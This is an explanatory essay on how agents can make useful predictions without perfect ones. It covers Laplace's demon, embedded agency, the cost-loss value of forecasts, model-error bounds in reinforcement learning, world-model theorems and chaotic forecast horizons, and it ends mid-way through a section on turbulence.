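# How agents can predict usefully without predicting perfectly

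## What perfect prediction would require

To predict is to work out how a system will behave before it does. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, an animal or a chess program. Every agent has to make some predictions. Agents act on what they expect to happen, and their expectations are nearly always rough. Physicists, control engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have each asked how a rough prediction can still be useful, and when it stops being useful. The usual standard of comparison is an imaginary being that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814.

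### Laplace's intellect

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), Laplace imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything that exists at one instant, and can analyse it all. It could describe the motion of the largest bodies and the lightest atom with one formula, and for it "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon.

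Laplace had astronomy in mind. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. The comet did return. Laplace thought the same regularity held everywhere, even in the path of a single molecule of air, and that a molecule's path seems less regular than a planet's only because people know less about it.

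Many readers have taken the passage as a promise that science would one day predict everything. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) suggests that Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* may have helped to spread this reading, and calls the demon a straw man that Laplace set up before turning to his real subject, the need for probability. "Straw man" is a little too strong, since Laplace did believe that the universe follows fixed laws. But he also wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had described. In *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, the physicist Bricmont asks why Laplace would state universal determinism in a book about probabilities, and answers that Laplace took incomplete knowledge for granted from the start.

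For Laplace, probability measures a mixture of knowledge and ignorance, as one of his examples shows. One of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white. Someone is about to draw a ball from urn C. A person who knows nothing more should put the chance of black at one third. A person who has learned that A is white should put it at one half, and a person who knows that A and B are both white can be certain of black. The urns' contents are the same in all three cases, so the probabilities differ only because the people know different things.

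*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) describes what perfect prediction would require using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. A state is a full description of a system at one moment, and the dynamics is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next. If x₀ is the state now and φₜ is the dynamics run forward over a time t, then the state at time t is φₜ(x₀). To predict that state exactly, Laplace's demon must know the true rule φₜ and the true starting state x₀, and must be able to calculate φₜ(x₀) for any t, as fast as it likes. Frigg and colleagues call these powers dynamical, observational and computational omniscience.

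Perfect prediction would require a description of the starting state that covers a very large region of space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes a woman who looks up at night, notices the blue light of Sirius and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, that light had not yet entered the solar system, so a complete description of the solar system at that time would not have settled what she did. Predicting her evening perfectly a month ahead would require knowing everything within a light-month of her, and predicting the whole future would require knowing the whole of space. Each quantity in the description would also have to be exact, and an exact value may need infinitely many digits.

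Small errors in the assumed laws can also make predictions badly wrong. In a simulated fish pond, Frigg and colleagues found that a formula whose one-step error never exceeded 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave badly misleading probabilities within eight steps. A perfect predictor would also need both enough computing power and enough speed to finish the calculation before the event.

Laplace also assumed, without saying so, that his intellect is outside the universe it predicts. It therefore doesn't have to predict its own calculations or allow for what happens when somebody hears its answer. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of predictability that differ on this condition. "External predictability" is what an observer outside the universe could foresee, given perfect knowledge of the laws and the starting state. "Embedded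 predictability" is what a part of the universe, such as a person or a very powerful computer, could foresee with the same knowledge. Laplace's thought experiment concerns only external predictability.

### A fixed future and a foreseeable one

Determinism means that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Predictability depends on whether someone can find out what will happen before it does. The two are easy to confuse, and the philosopher Karl Popper even defined determinism in terms of prediction.

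Bricmont uses a clock to distinguish determinism from predictability. If someone locks a regular clock in a drawer, people who can't see its hands can no longer predict its reading, but its mechanism hasn't changed. Predictability therefore depends on who is predicting, since the person with the key can still check the clock. As Bricmont says, ignorance alone doesn't show that nature is indeterministic. The best-known example is chaos, in which a system follows deterministic rules but small errors in the starting state grow exponentially and prevent accurate long forecasts.

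A world can also be largely predictable without being deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary world that follows strict laws, except that a few particles appear from nowhere about once every thousand years in any region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism is false there because the laws don't settle everything that happens, but a farmer or an astronomer would hardly ever have reason to notice. The encyclopedia concludes that determinism and predictability have no logical connection for finite agents inside a world.

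Even if no forecaster can predict the weather three months ahead, the atmosphere may still obey deterministic laws. Believing in such laws is not by itself a reason to expect a good forecast. Whether nature is deterministic is a question for fundamental physics, and an agent deciding what to do can usually set it aside.

### Agents inside the world

Real agents fall short of the intellect in several ways. Their instruments are imprecise and reach only a small region, their memory is finite, and they have limited time to calculate before they must act. They are also part of what they are trying to predict, and better equipment would not change that.

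*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational action, explains that last difficulty through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and he can hold all of it in his mind, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she models. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of stuff, and no clean boundary separates its effects on her from her effects on it. She can also reason about herself and change herself, for better or worse.

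Much of the mathematics of rational choice describes Alexei. The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment that could be producing its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. All the environments it considers are computable, but AIXI itself is not, so no computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like this dualistic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory behind AIXI to agents that predict their own behaviour along with the environment's, calls them "decoupled". In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter himself try to prove, for one variant of AIXI, the failures that people commonly allege against it as a model of an embedded agent.

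In *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant list what an agent larger than its environment can do. It can hold an exact model of the environment, think through the consequences of every possible course of action, and, if it is unsure which environment it faces, consider every candidate. An embedded agent, which is part of its environment, can't do any of this in a straightforward way. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include the agent in full detail. That part of the model alone would be as big as the agent, leaving no room for the rest of the world.

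Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a short description can specify an enormous world. An agent might know the true physics and starting conditions, both of which could be compact, and still work out their consequences only very roughly because it lacks the time and memory. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. An agent's size therefore limits its knowledge of the world's detailed state as it develops much more than its knowledge of the laws.

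In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the size limit precisely. They model the world as a computation that applies one simple rule everywhere, as in Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a pattern occupying a finite patch of cells, and the rule that runs the rest of the world also carries out the agent's "thinking". They prove that the agent's capacity can never exceed the size of its patch, so there are some ways of responding to inputs that it cannot carry out. A larger patch makes a more capable agent, but the patch is still a finite part of an unbounded grid, so the agent's capacity remains limited.

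### What "perfect" can mean

People who say that perfect prediction is impossible may be making different claims, and the arguments for one claim do not apply to the others.

People who speak of perfect prediction may mean predicting the exact course of events, such as where a comet will be at a given minute. That would require everything Laplace's demon is supposed to have, as well as deterministic laws. If the laws are stochastic, even a complete description of the present fixes only the probabilities of what comes next, so nobody, including the demon, could know the exact course in advance.

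Perfect prediction may instead mean giving exact probabilities. Frigg and colleagues say that in a stochastic universe the demon would issue perfect probability forecasts. They also give the demon a Senior Apprentice, who lives in a deterministic universe, knows its true laws and can calculate without limit, but whose instruments are slightly imprecise. Because of chaos, she cannot say exactly which state the system will be in next month. But she can carry her initial uncertainty forward through the true dynamics without adding any error, so her probabilities are the best anyone could draw from her measurements.

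Or they may mean predicting everything exactly, including the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers argue that no part of a deterministic universe could predict all of that universe's future, even with unlimited measurement and calculation, because a prediction is itself an event that other things can react to. Their proof does not by itself rule out an exact forecast of a pendulum in the next room, which will swing the same way whatever anyone says about it.

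### What makes a prediction useful

An agent making a decision rarely needs any of these. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency, which is agreement with what the forecaster really thinks; quality, which is agreement with what then happens; and value, which is the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, quote Murphy as saying that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions. Their examples range from a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella to a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city.

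A prediction is useful to an agent if the agent chooses better with it than without it, on average over occasions of the same kind. The definition uses an average because bad luck can follow even a sound forecast. By this definition, a more accurate prediction is not always more useful. A rainfall forecast correct to the millimetre doesn't help someone who will stay indoors regardless, while "probably wet" may be all a commuter needs.

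Suppose a passenger lives five minutes' walk from her bus stop, and her phone shows the bus two kilometres from the stop. The full state of this system would include every particle of the bus, the street and the passenger, but she uses only two numbers, the bus's distance from the stop and her own. This simplification is a coarse-graining, a mapping that sends many detailed states to one simplified state and so discards information. The bus is "two kilometres away" whether it is half-empty or crowded, and whether its driver is new or experienced. The real dynamics includes traffic lights and a man at the previous stop looking for his ticket. Her model, which is whatever she uses to derive her predictions, replaces these details with the rule that buses on this road average about twenty kilometres an hour. She predicts that the bus will arrive in six minutes, so she should leave now.

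Her prediction will be off by at least some seconds and perhaps by a couple of minutes. It is still useful, because without it she would have finished her coffee and missed the bus. Knowing the arrival time to a tenth of a second would not change what she does. Some of the information she left out could matter, though. A full bus may drive straight past, and she cannot predict that from her two numbers. She is also a small part of the system she is predicting. If the driver sees her hurrying and waits, when the bus leaves depends on how she acted on her forecast.

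A woman walking to her bus stop looks up, sees the bus already at the last set of lights, and starts to run. She is using feedback, which means choosing each action based on new observations of the system one is trying to steer. If she had fixed her walking pace before leaving home and never looked up, she would have needed a much better model of the traffic. Because she can look and run, her forecast only had to be good enough to tell her roughly when to leave.

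## Deciding how accurate a prediction needs to be

The accuracy a prediction needs depends on the decision. A forecast accurate to a couple of minutes was enough for the passenger walking to her bus, but it would be useless to someone with ninety seconds to change trains. For simple decisions, anyone can calculate the accuracy needed. Meteorologists do this with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century.

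### Protecting against a loss

Suppose frost strikes an orchard on 30% of days and does 100 of damage each time. The grower can prevent the damage by spraying her trees, which costs 20 a day. Without a forecast, she does better to spray every day, at an average cost of 20 a day, than never to spray, at an average cost of 30. With a perfect forecast, she would spray only on the 30% of days when frost was coming, and her average cost would fall to 6.

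Her actual forecast is poor. It gives a warning on 40% of days, and only 60% of the warnings are right. Frost also follows 10% of the all-clears. If she sprays after every warning, she spends an average of 8 a day on spraying. Frost occurs without a warning on 6% of days and costs her another 6 a day on average, so her total is 14. She saves 6 a day, and a perfect forecast would have saved her 14, so this one recovers 43% of the possible saving. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, calls this fraction the value of a forecast.

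A second grower faces the same frosts and has the same forecast, but protection costs her 70. Without a forecast, she never protects her crop and loses 30 on average. If she followed the warnings, she would spend 28 on protection and lose 6 to unexpected frosts, a total of 34. She should ignore the forecast, so it is worth nothing to her.

Suppose the probability of frost is q, protection costs C and frost would cause damage L. Protecting costs C whether or not frost comes, and not protecting costs qL on average, so protecting is cheaper when q is greater than C/L, which meteorologists call the cost-loss ratio. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* gives forecast users the same rule. In the example, a warning raises the probability of frost from 30% to 60%, and an all-clear lowers it to 10%. A grower with a ratio of 0.2 should protect at 60% but not at 10%, so the forecast changes what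 she does. For a grower with a ratio of 0.7, neither probability is high enough to justify protection.

| Cost of protecting | Best average cost with no forecast | Average cost if she follows this forecast | Average cost with a perfect forecast | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 1.5 | none |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 57% |
| 50 | 30 | 26 | 15 | 27% |
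| 70 | 30 | 34 | 21 | none |

This forecast helps anyone whose protection costs between 10 and 60. It helps most at 30, where the cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of frost and a grower without a forecast would do equally well on average by spraying or not spraying. Growers outside that range need a more accurate forecast. If protection costs 70, more than 70% of warnings must be right. If it costs 5, frost must follow fewer than 5% of all-clears, because otherwise the grower should spray even after an all-clear.

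Real forecasts have similar limits. Richardson examined single yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead, made in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. The few published estimates of real ratios he cites are mostly low: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. For users with such low ratios, a forecaster's main task is to make the all-clears reliable.

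A forecaster can serve more people by giving a probability, because each user can then apply their own threshold. Weather services get these probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared an ensemble with a single forecast in predicting unusually warm temperatures one day ahead. The single forecast had value for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble had value for those with ratios between 0.01 and 0.71. The threshold rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that frost occurs on about 20% of the days when the forecast gives it a 20% chance.

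The cost-loss model also assumes that people can put a number on every outcome and care only about their long-run average. If a single bad night would bankrupt a grower, they have good reason to protect their crop at a lower probability than C/L.

### When a more accurate forecast is less useful

The poor frost forecast is right on 78% of days. A more cautious forecaster, who warns only when she is certain, might warn on 15% of days, always correctly, and miss half of the frosts. She would be right on 85% of days. But her forecasts would raise the average cost from 14 to 18 for the grower whose protection costs 20, while lowering it from 30 to 25.5 for the grower whose protection costs 70.

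"Percentage right" is therefore a bad guide for both growers, because it treats a missed frost and a false alarm as equally serious. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, give the extreme example of a weather service that is always wrong. A sensible user would still do very well by preparing for the opposite of every forecast. They also point out that a forecaster can detect more events just by predicting them more often, which makes the forecasts worse for anyone harmed by false alarms.

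Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found the same kind of reversal in modern weather models. They compared the main ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, using forecasts for Europe in 2021. The two scored about equally on a standard measure of accuracy for temperature 15 days ahead. They then simulated growers who used the forecasts to decide when to protect crops from frost. With the machine-learning model, costs were up to 15% lower for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, but up to 11% higher for crops that mild cold can damage. The percentages don't describe any actual farm, because Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions and made up plausible ones. The results still show that forecasts with similar general accuracy scores can differ in ways that matter to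 a particular user.

The gap between the models was much smaller when the simulated user was a wind-power company choosing how much electricity to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the company's decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, so its costs reflect the forecast's overall accuracy. A frost decision depends only on temperatures near the point where plants die.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Richardson reports that when forecasters rescale this score to compare a forecast with the long-run frequencies, the result equals the forecast's overall value to a population of users spread evenly over every cost-loss ratio. A general accuracy score is therefore a sensible target for a forecaster who doesn't know who will use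 the forecast, but a grower who knows her own costs can do better by checking the forecast at her own threshold.

### Errors over a sequence of choices

Spraying the trees today doesn't affect whether frost comes tomorrow. In many other problems, each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so an error in the agent's model can carry over from one step to the next. Computer scientists study such problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience how to collect reward.

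Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a reward and a probability of moving to each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

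Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced a result now known as the simulation lemma, which limits how wrong a policy's predicted value can be when the model is slightly wrong at every step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set it out with its constants. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are wrong by at most ε. Suppose also that at each step the model puts at most a fraction η of the probability on the wrong next states. For example, if the true chances of two outcomes are 30% and 70% and the model has 31% and 69%, then η is 0.01. The lemma is

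|true value − predicted value| ≤ ε/(1−γ) + γη/(1−γ)²

(Lobel and Parr write the second term with ε_T/2 in place of η, because they add up the differences over all next states and so count each misplaced piece of probability twice.)

The constants are easy to check. A reward error of ε at every step adds up to ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ). Every state's value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so moving a fraction η of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the expected value of the next state by at most η/(1−γ), which the discount multiplies by γ. This error can recur at every later step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1−γ). When the horizon is long, errors in predicting the next state therefore matter more than errors in predicting reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises the lemma by saying that the loss grows with the square of the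 horizon.

That summary holds only while the errors are small. The argument above adds another η of misplaced probability at each step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−η)ᵗ, so the misplaced probability never exceeds 1. If the rewards are exactly right, their improved bound simplifies to γη/[(1−γ)(1−γ+γη)]. The table applies both bounds to a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step.

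| Discount γ | Effective horizon | Greatest possible value | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

A 1% error per step might be harmless over ten steps but ruinous over a thousand. To guarantee that the predicted value is off by at most a tenth of the maximum, the model can misplace about 1.2% of the probability per step over 10 steps, but only about 0.11% over 100.

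Lobel and Parr also prove that no better general bound exists, using an example with two states. In the real environment, an agent in the good state stays there forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The model wrongly includes a small chance, η, of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. This small error has the largest effect the bound allows, because an agent in the model can never return to the good state. In most environments, some errors cancel out and others concern states the agent never visits, so the actual error can be far below the bound.

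An agent that picks the policy its model rates highest can lose up to twice the model's error in estimating value, since the model may overrate that policy and underrate the best one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that the agent will still choose correctly if the best option beats the next best by more than twice the error. For example, a chess player who can win a queen for nothing doesn't need to evaluate the position to the nearest hundredth of a pawn to choose that move.

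The same paper compares two ways for an agent to choose between options. The agent can simulate what each option leads to and then score the result. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the estimated score could be off by as much as 0.5 after fifty steps, plus any error in the scoring. Alternatively, the agent can predict the score directly. If those predictions are never off by more than 0.05, the option it picks will score at most 0.10 below the best one, however many steps lie between the choice and the result. But predicting distant results that accurately may be hard, and the trained predictor can only estimate how well an option will score.

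### Getting the value right without getting the world right

Since the general bound cannot be improved, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from changing what the model learns to get right. Grimm and colleagues had already proposed one way to do this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They argued that an agent with limited memory should use it for whatever helps the agent compare plans.

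The definition of value equivalence uses the Bellman update, a basic step in planning. The agent starts with a guess, v, at how much each state is worth. For a given policy, the update replaces the guess for each state with the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected v of the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for chosen sets of policies and guesses, if it gives the same updates as the environment for all of them, even if it is wrong about everything else.

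A merchant is deciding whether to send cargo by sea or by road. The ship has a 10% chance of reaching the north quay, a 50% chance of reaching the south quay, and a 40% chance of missing the tide. Reaching either quay is worth 10 to her, missing the tide is worth nothing, and sending the cargo by road is worth 4. Her model assigns a 60% chance to the north quay and no chance to the south quay. It misplaces half of the probability, which is terrible by the standard of the simulation lemma. But the value it predicts for the voyage, 6, is exactly right, so she correctly chooses the sea.

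Now suppose a customer is waiting at the south quay, and cargo that arrives anywhere else is worthless. The voyage is worth 5, but her model gives it a value of 0, so she wrongly sends the cargo by road. Her model hasn't changed, but it was never accurate enough for this decision.

Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of several earlier programs, including MuZero, which plans with a learned model to play board games and video games. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), contrasts value-equivalent models with classical ones, which may represent details irrelevant to the task because their designers ignored how the models would be used.

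In an extreme case, an agent can act perfectly while understanding almost nothing about its environment. Suppose an agent has two actions. One always earns the greatest reward the environment allows, and the other sends the agent into a chaotic region where nobody could predict even the next step. The best policy is to take the first action every time. The agent can learn to do that without any model of the chaotic region, because it only needs to know that nothing there could earn a greater reward.

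The example shows that an agent can do well in an environment it can't predict, but it doesn't show that safe options this good are common. If the safe action gave only half the maximum reward, the agent would need to know whether the chaotic region gave more than that on average. It still wouldn't need to predict the course of events there.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to contradict this, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. People often cite the theorem as proof that successful control requires a model of the world.

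Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its title implies. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that minimises the entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero when the same outcome occurs every time. Under several strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby showed that such a regulator must be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. They counted the regulator's rule for turning states into actions as a model of the system.

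Richens and colleagues object that the rule might assign the same action to every state. For example, if a wine cellar stays at 12 °C in all weather as long as its vent is shut, the best regulator keeps the vent shut. This regulator is deterministic and the temperature never varies, but nobody could learn anything about the weather by studying it. Minimising entropy also isn't the same as achieving a goal. A heater that held the cellar at exactly 45 °C would minimise entropy equally well but ruin the wine.

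In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth proposed a repair. Suppose the regulator must store a summary of its observations before it learns which of many possible goals it must pursue. If the goals are varied enough, a summary that serves all of them must preserve the probability of each state of the system, given those observations. In this version, the regulator needs a model because it must be ready for many tasks. A regulator with only one task, such as keeping a cellar cool, might still need no summary.

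### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents with many goals. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

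They assume that the agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1−δ) times the best possible chance, so a δ of 0.1 means that it does at least 90% as well as an ideal agent. They then prove that someone who could only give the agent goals and watch its choices could work out the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

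√[2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose one step of a repair succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent must try it 50 times. The agent begins with action A to bet that the step will succeed at most k times, or with action B to bet that it will succeed more than k times, and it achieves its goal if the bet is correct. A competent agent chooses B when k is 2 and A when k is 40. An ideal agent switches when k is about 15, and dividing 15 by 50 gives the probability, 30%. A less competent agent may switch a little too early or too late, which the bound allows for.

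A goal with fifty attempts has depth 101. At that depth, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true probability if δ is 0.1, and within 0.1 even if the agent does only half as well as an ideal one. Making the goals a hundred times deeper makes the estimate ten times as precise. But the bound is loose for rare events. For a transition that happens one time in a thousand, the error at depth 101 could be nearly five times the probability, so an agent can meet the standard while knowing very little about unlikely events.

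Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to handle a wide range of long tasks must learn a model of the world, even if its designers never gave it one. They also prove that this isn't true of an agent that cares only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely, so its choices don't usefully narrow down the probabilities.

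An experiment tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals, and their choices revealed the environment's probabilities more accurately, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. But the environment was tiny, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent in an ordinary house.

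Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state, if δ is below one half. He also shows that, for deterministic agents that see the full state, goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough. Oddly, even an agent that can't tell any of the states apart must know how they lead to one another. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. In the bets he uses, moving at random works as well as any other way of moving, and the agent's only real decision is which bet to take. If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, it could be ideal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

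The required accuracy comes from the bets, because an agent that can bet well on how often each transition happens must have information about those frequencies in some form. Few practical tasks demand this much. A delivery robot doesn't need to know whether a door sticks more than 15 times in 50, although it may need to know whether the door sticks often enough to make another route faster. The theorem establishes that competence at *all* of these goals requires an accurate model, but it doesn't establish how much of that model a robot needs for the jobs people will actually give it. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't prove that an agent plans with the information its choices reveal.

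Value equivalence leads to the same conclusion. A model that must give the right Bellman update for only a few guesses at how much each state is worth can be wrong in many ways, like the merchant's, but if it must be right for every guess, its expected rewards and probabilities must all be correct. If the guess is that every state is worth nothing, the update is just the expected reward, so the model must get that right. If the guess is that one state is worth 1 and the rest nothing, the update also includes γ times the probability of moving to that state, so the model must get that probability right too, and the same applies to every other state. The merchant's model gives the wrong update if she values only the south quay.

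Each new goal can therefore turn a harmless error into a harmful one. A grower who decides only when to spray needs a forecast that is reliable on either side of one threshold. A weather service with thousands of unknown users needs to be right over the whole range of temperatures. An agent that must carry out long tasks on request needs accurate probabilities for the common transitions in its environment, but even that agent doesn't need Laplace's complete description of the world. The states in these theorems can be as coarse as "the ship is at the south quay", as long as they are detailed enough to express the agent's goals and the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

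## Working out how far ahead a system can be predicted

Once an agent knows how large an error it can tolerate, it can estimate how long its forecasts will stay within that limit. To do this, it needs to know how wrong its description of the starting state is and how fast such errors grow. For the simplest chaotic systems, it can then calculate the estimate with one line of algebra.

### The horizon formula

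Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start in almost the same state, separated by a small difference δ₀. On average the difference grows exponentially, so after a time t it is about

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. If one copy stands for the real system and the other for the agent's forecast, δ is the error in the forecast. An agent that can tolerate an error of Δ has a good enough forecast until δ₀e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

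T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the forecast horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than knowing the long-run frequencies. For an agent that tolerates less error, forecasts stop being useful sooner.

Forecast time grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better measurements help little. Halving the starting error adds the same amount of time each time, (ln 2)/λ, which is how long an error takes to double. If errors double every day, instruments twice as accurate give one more day of useful forecasts. Ten more days would require instruments about a thousand times as accurate.

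A chaotic system can still be predictable for a very long time. An error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in the time 1/λ, which is 36 days for the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion and about five million years for the Solar System.

An agent that knows a system is chaotic therefore still knows very little about how far ahead it can predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose work in the 1960s made chaos famous, wrote that the theory guaranteeing that weather forecasts eventually fail doesn't show how fast they fail (Lorenz, 1975). Researchers have to measure the rate, and according to Lorenz (1982), most estimates for the atmosphere come from running a model from two or more similar starting states and seeing how quickly the runs separate.

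### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In an article for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Heninger calculates the growth rate for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand at the corners of a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The ball rolls without friction, and the player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

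Two balls head for the same disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface at which it arrived, so the two paths now diverge by at least twice that angle, 2d/R. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the balls are at least L × 2d/R apart, which is 5d with these measurements. Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

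An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces, which multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million. If one ball then hit the centre of a disk, the other would miss the disk completely. The horizon formula gives the number of bounces for other starting errors.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
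| 0.01 millimetres | 4.7 |
| 10 nanometres | 9.0 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| A thousandth of an atom | 16.2 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict more than 12 bounces. The ball's path follows from simple geometry, so the obstacle isn't a lack of thought.

The exact number is less secure than the argument. Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a speed, rules out placing the ball more accurately than the width of an atom. For a ball weighing 80 grams, the principle alone would allow an error about ten million times smaller. But even that would add only ten bounces. (The game's lesson for skill is a separate question, since good players keep the ball away from the disks.)

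### When smaller errors grow faster

The pinball error grows at the same rate whether it is the size of an atom or a grain of sand. In the atmosphere, however, errors in small, quick features grow much faster than errors in large, slow ones. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm hours and a cyclone days.

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Two states of such a fluid that differ by a small observational error will, within a limited time, differ as much as two states picked at random, and reducing the initial error does not lengthen that time. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue that Lorenz meant this by "the butterfly effect", a phrase most people now use for ordinary chaos.

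This seems to contradict the horizon formula, in which a small enough starting error can make the horizon as long as you like. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) recounts the meteorologist Douglas Lilly's simple explanation of how the horizon could stay finite. A turbulent fluid contains swirls of many sizes. The time a swirl takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power of two thirds, so a swirl one eighth as wide turns over in a quarter of the time. Lilly assumed that an error in swirls of one size spreads to the next larger size in about one turnover.

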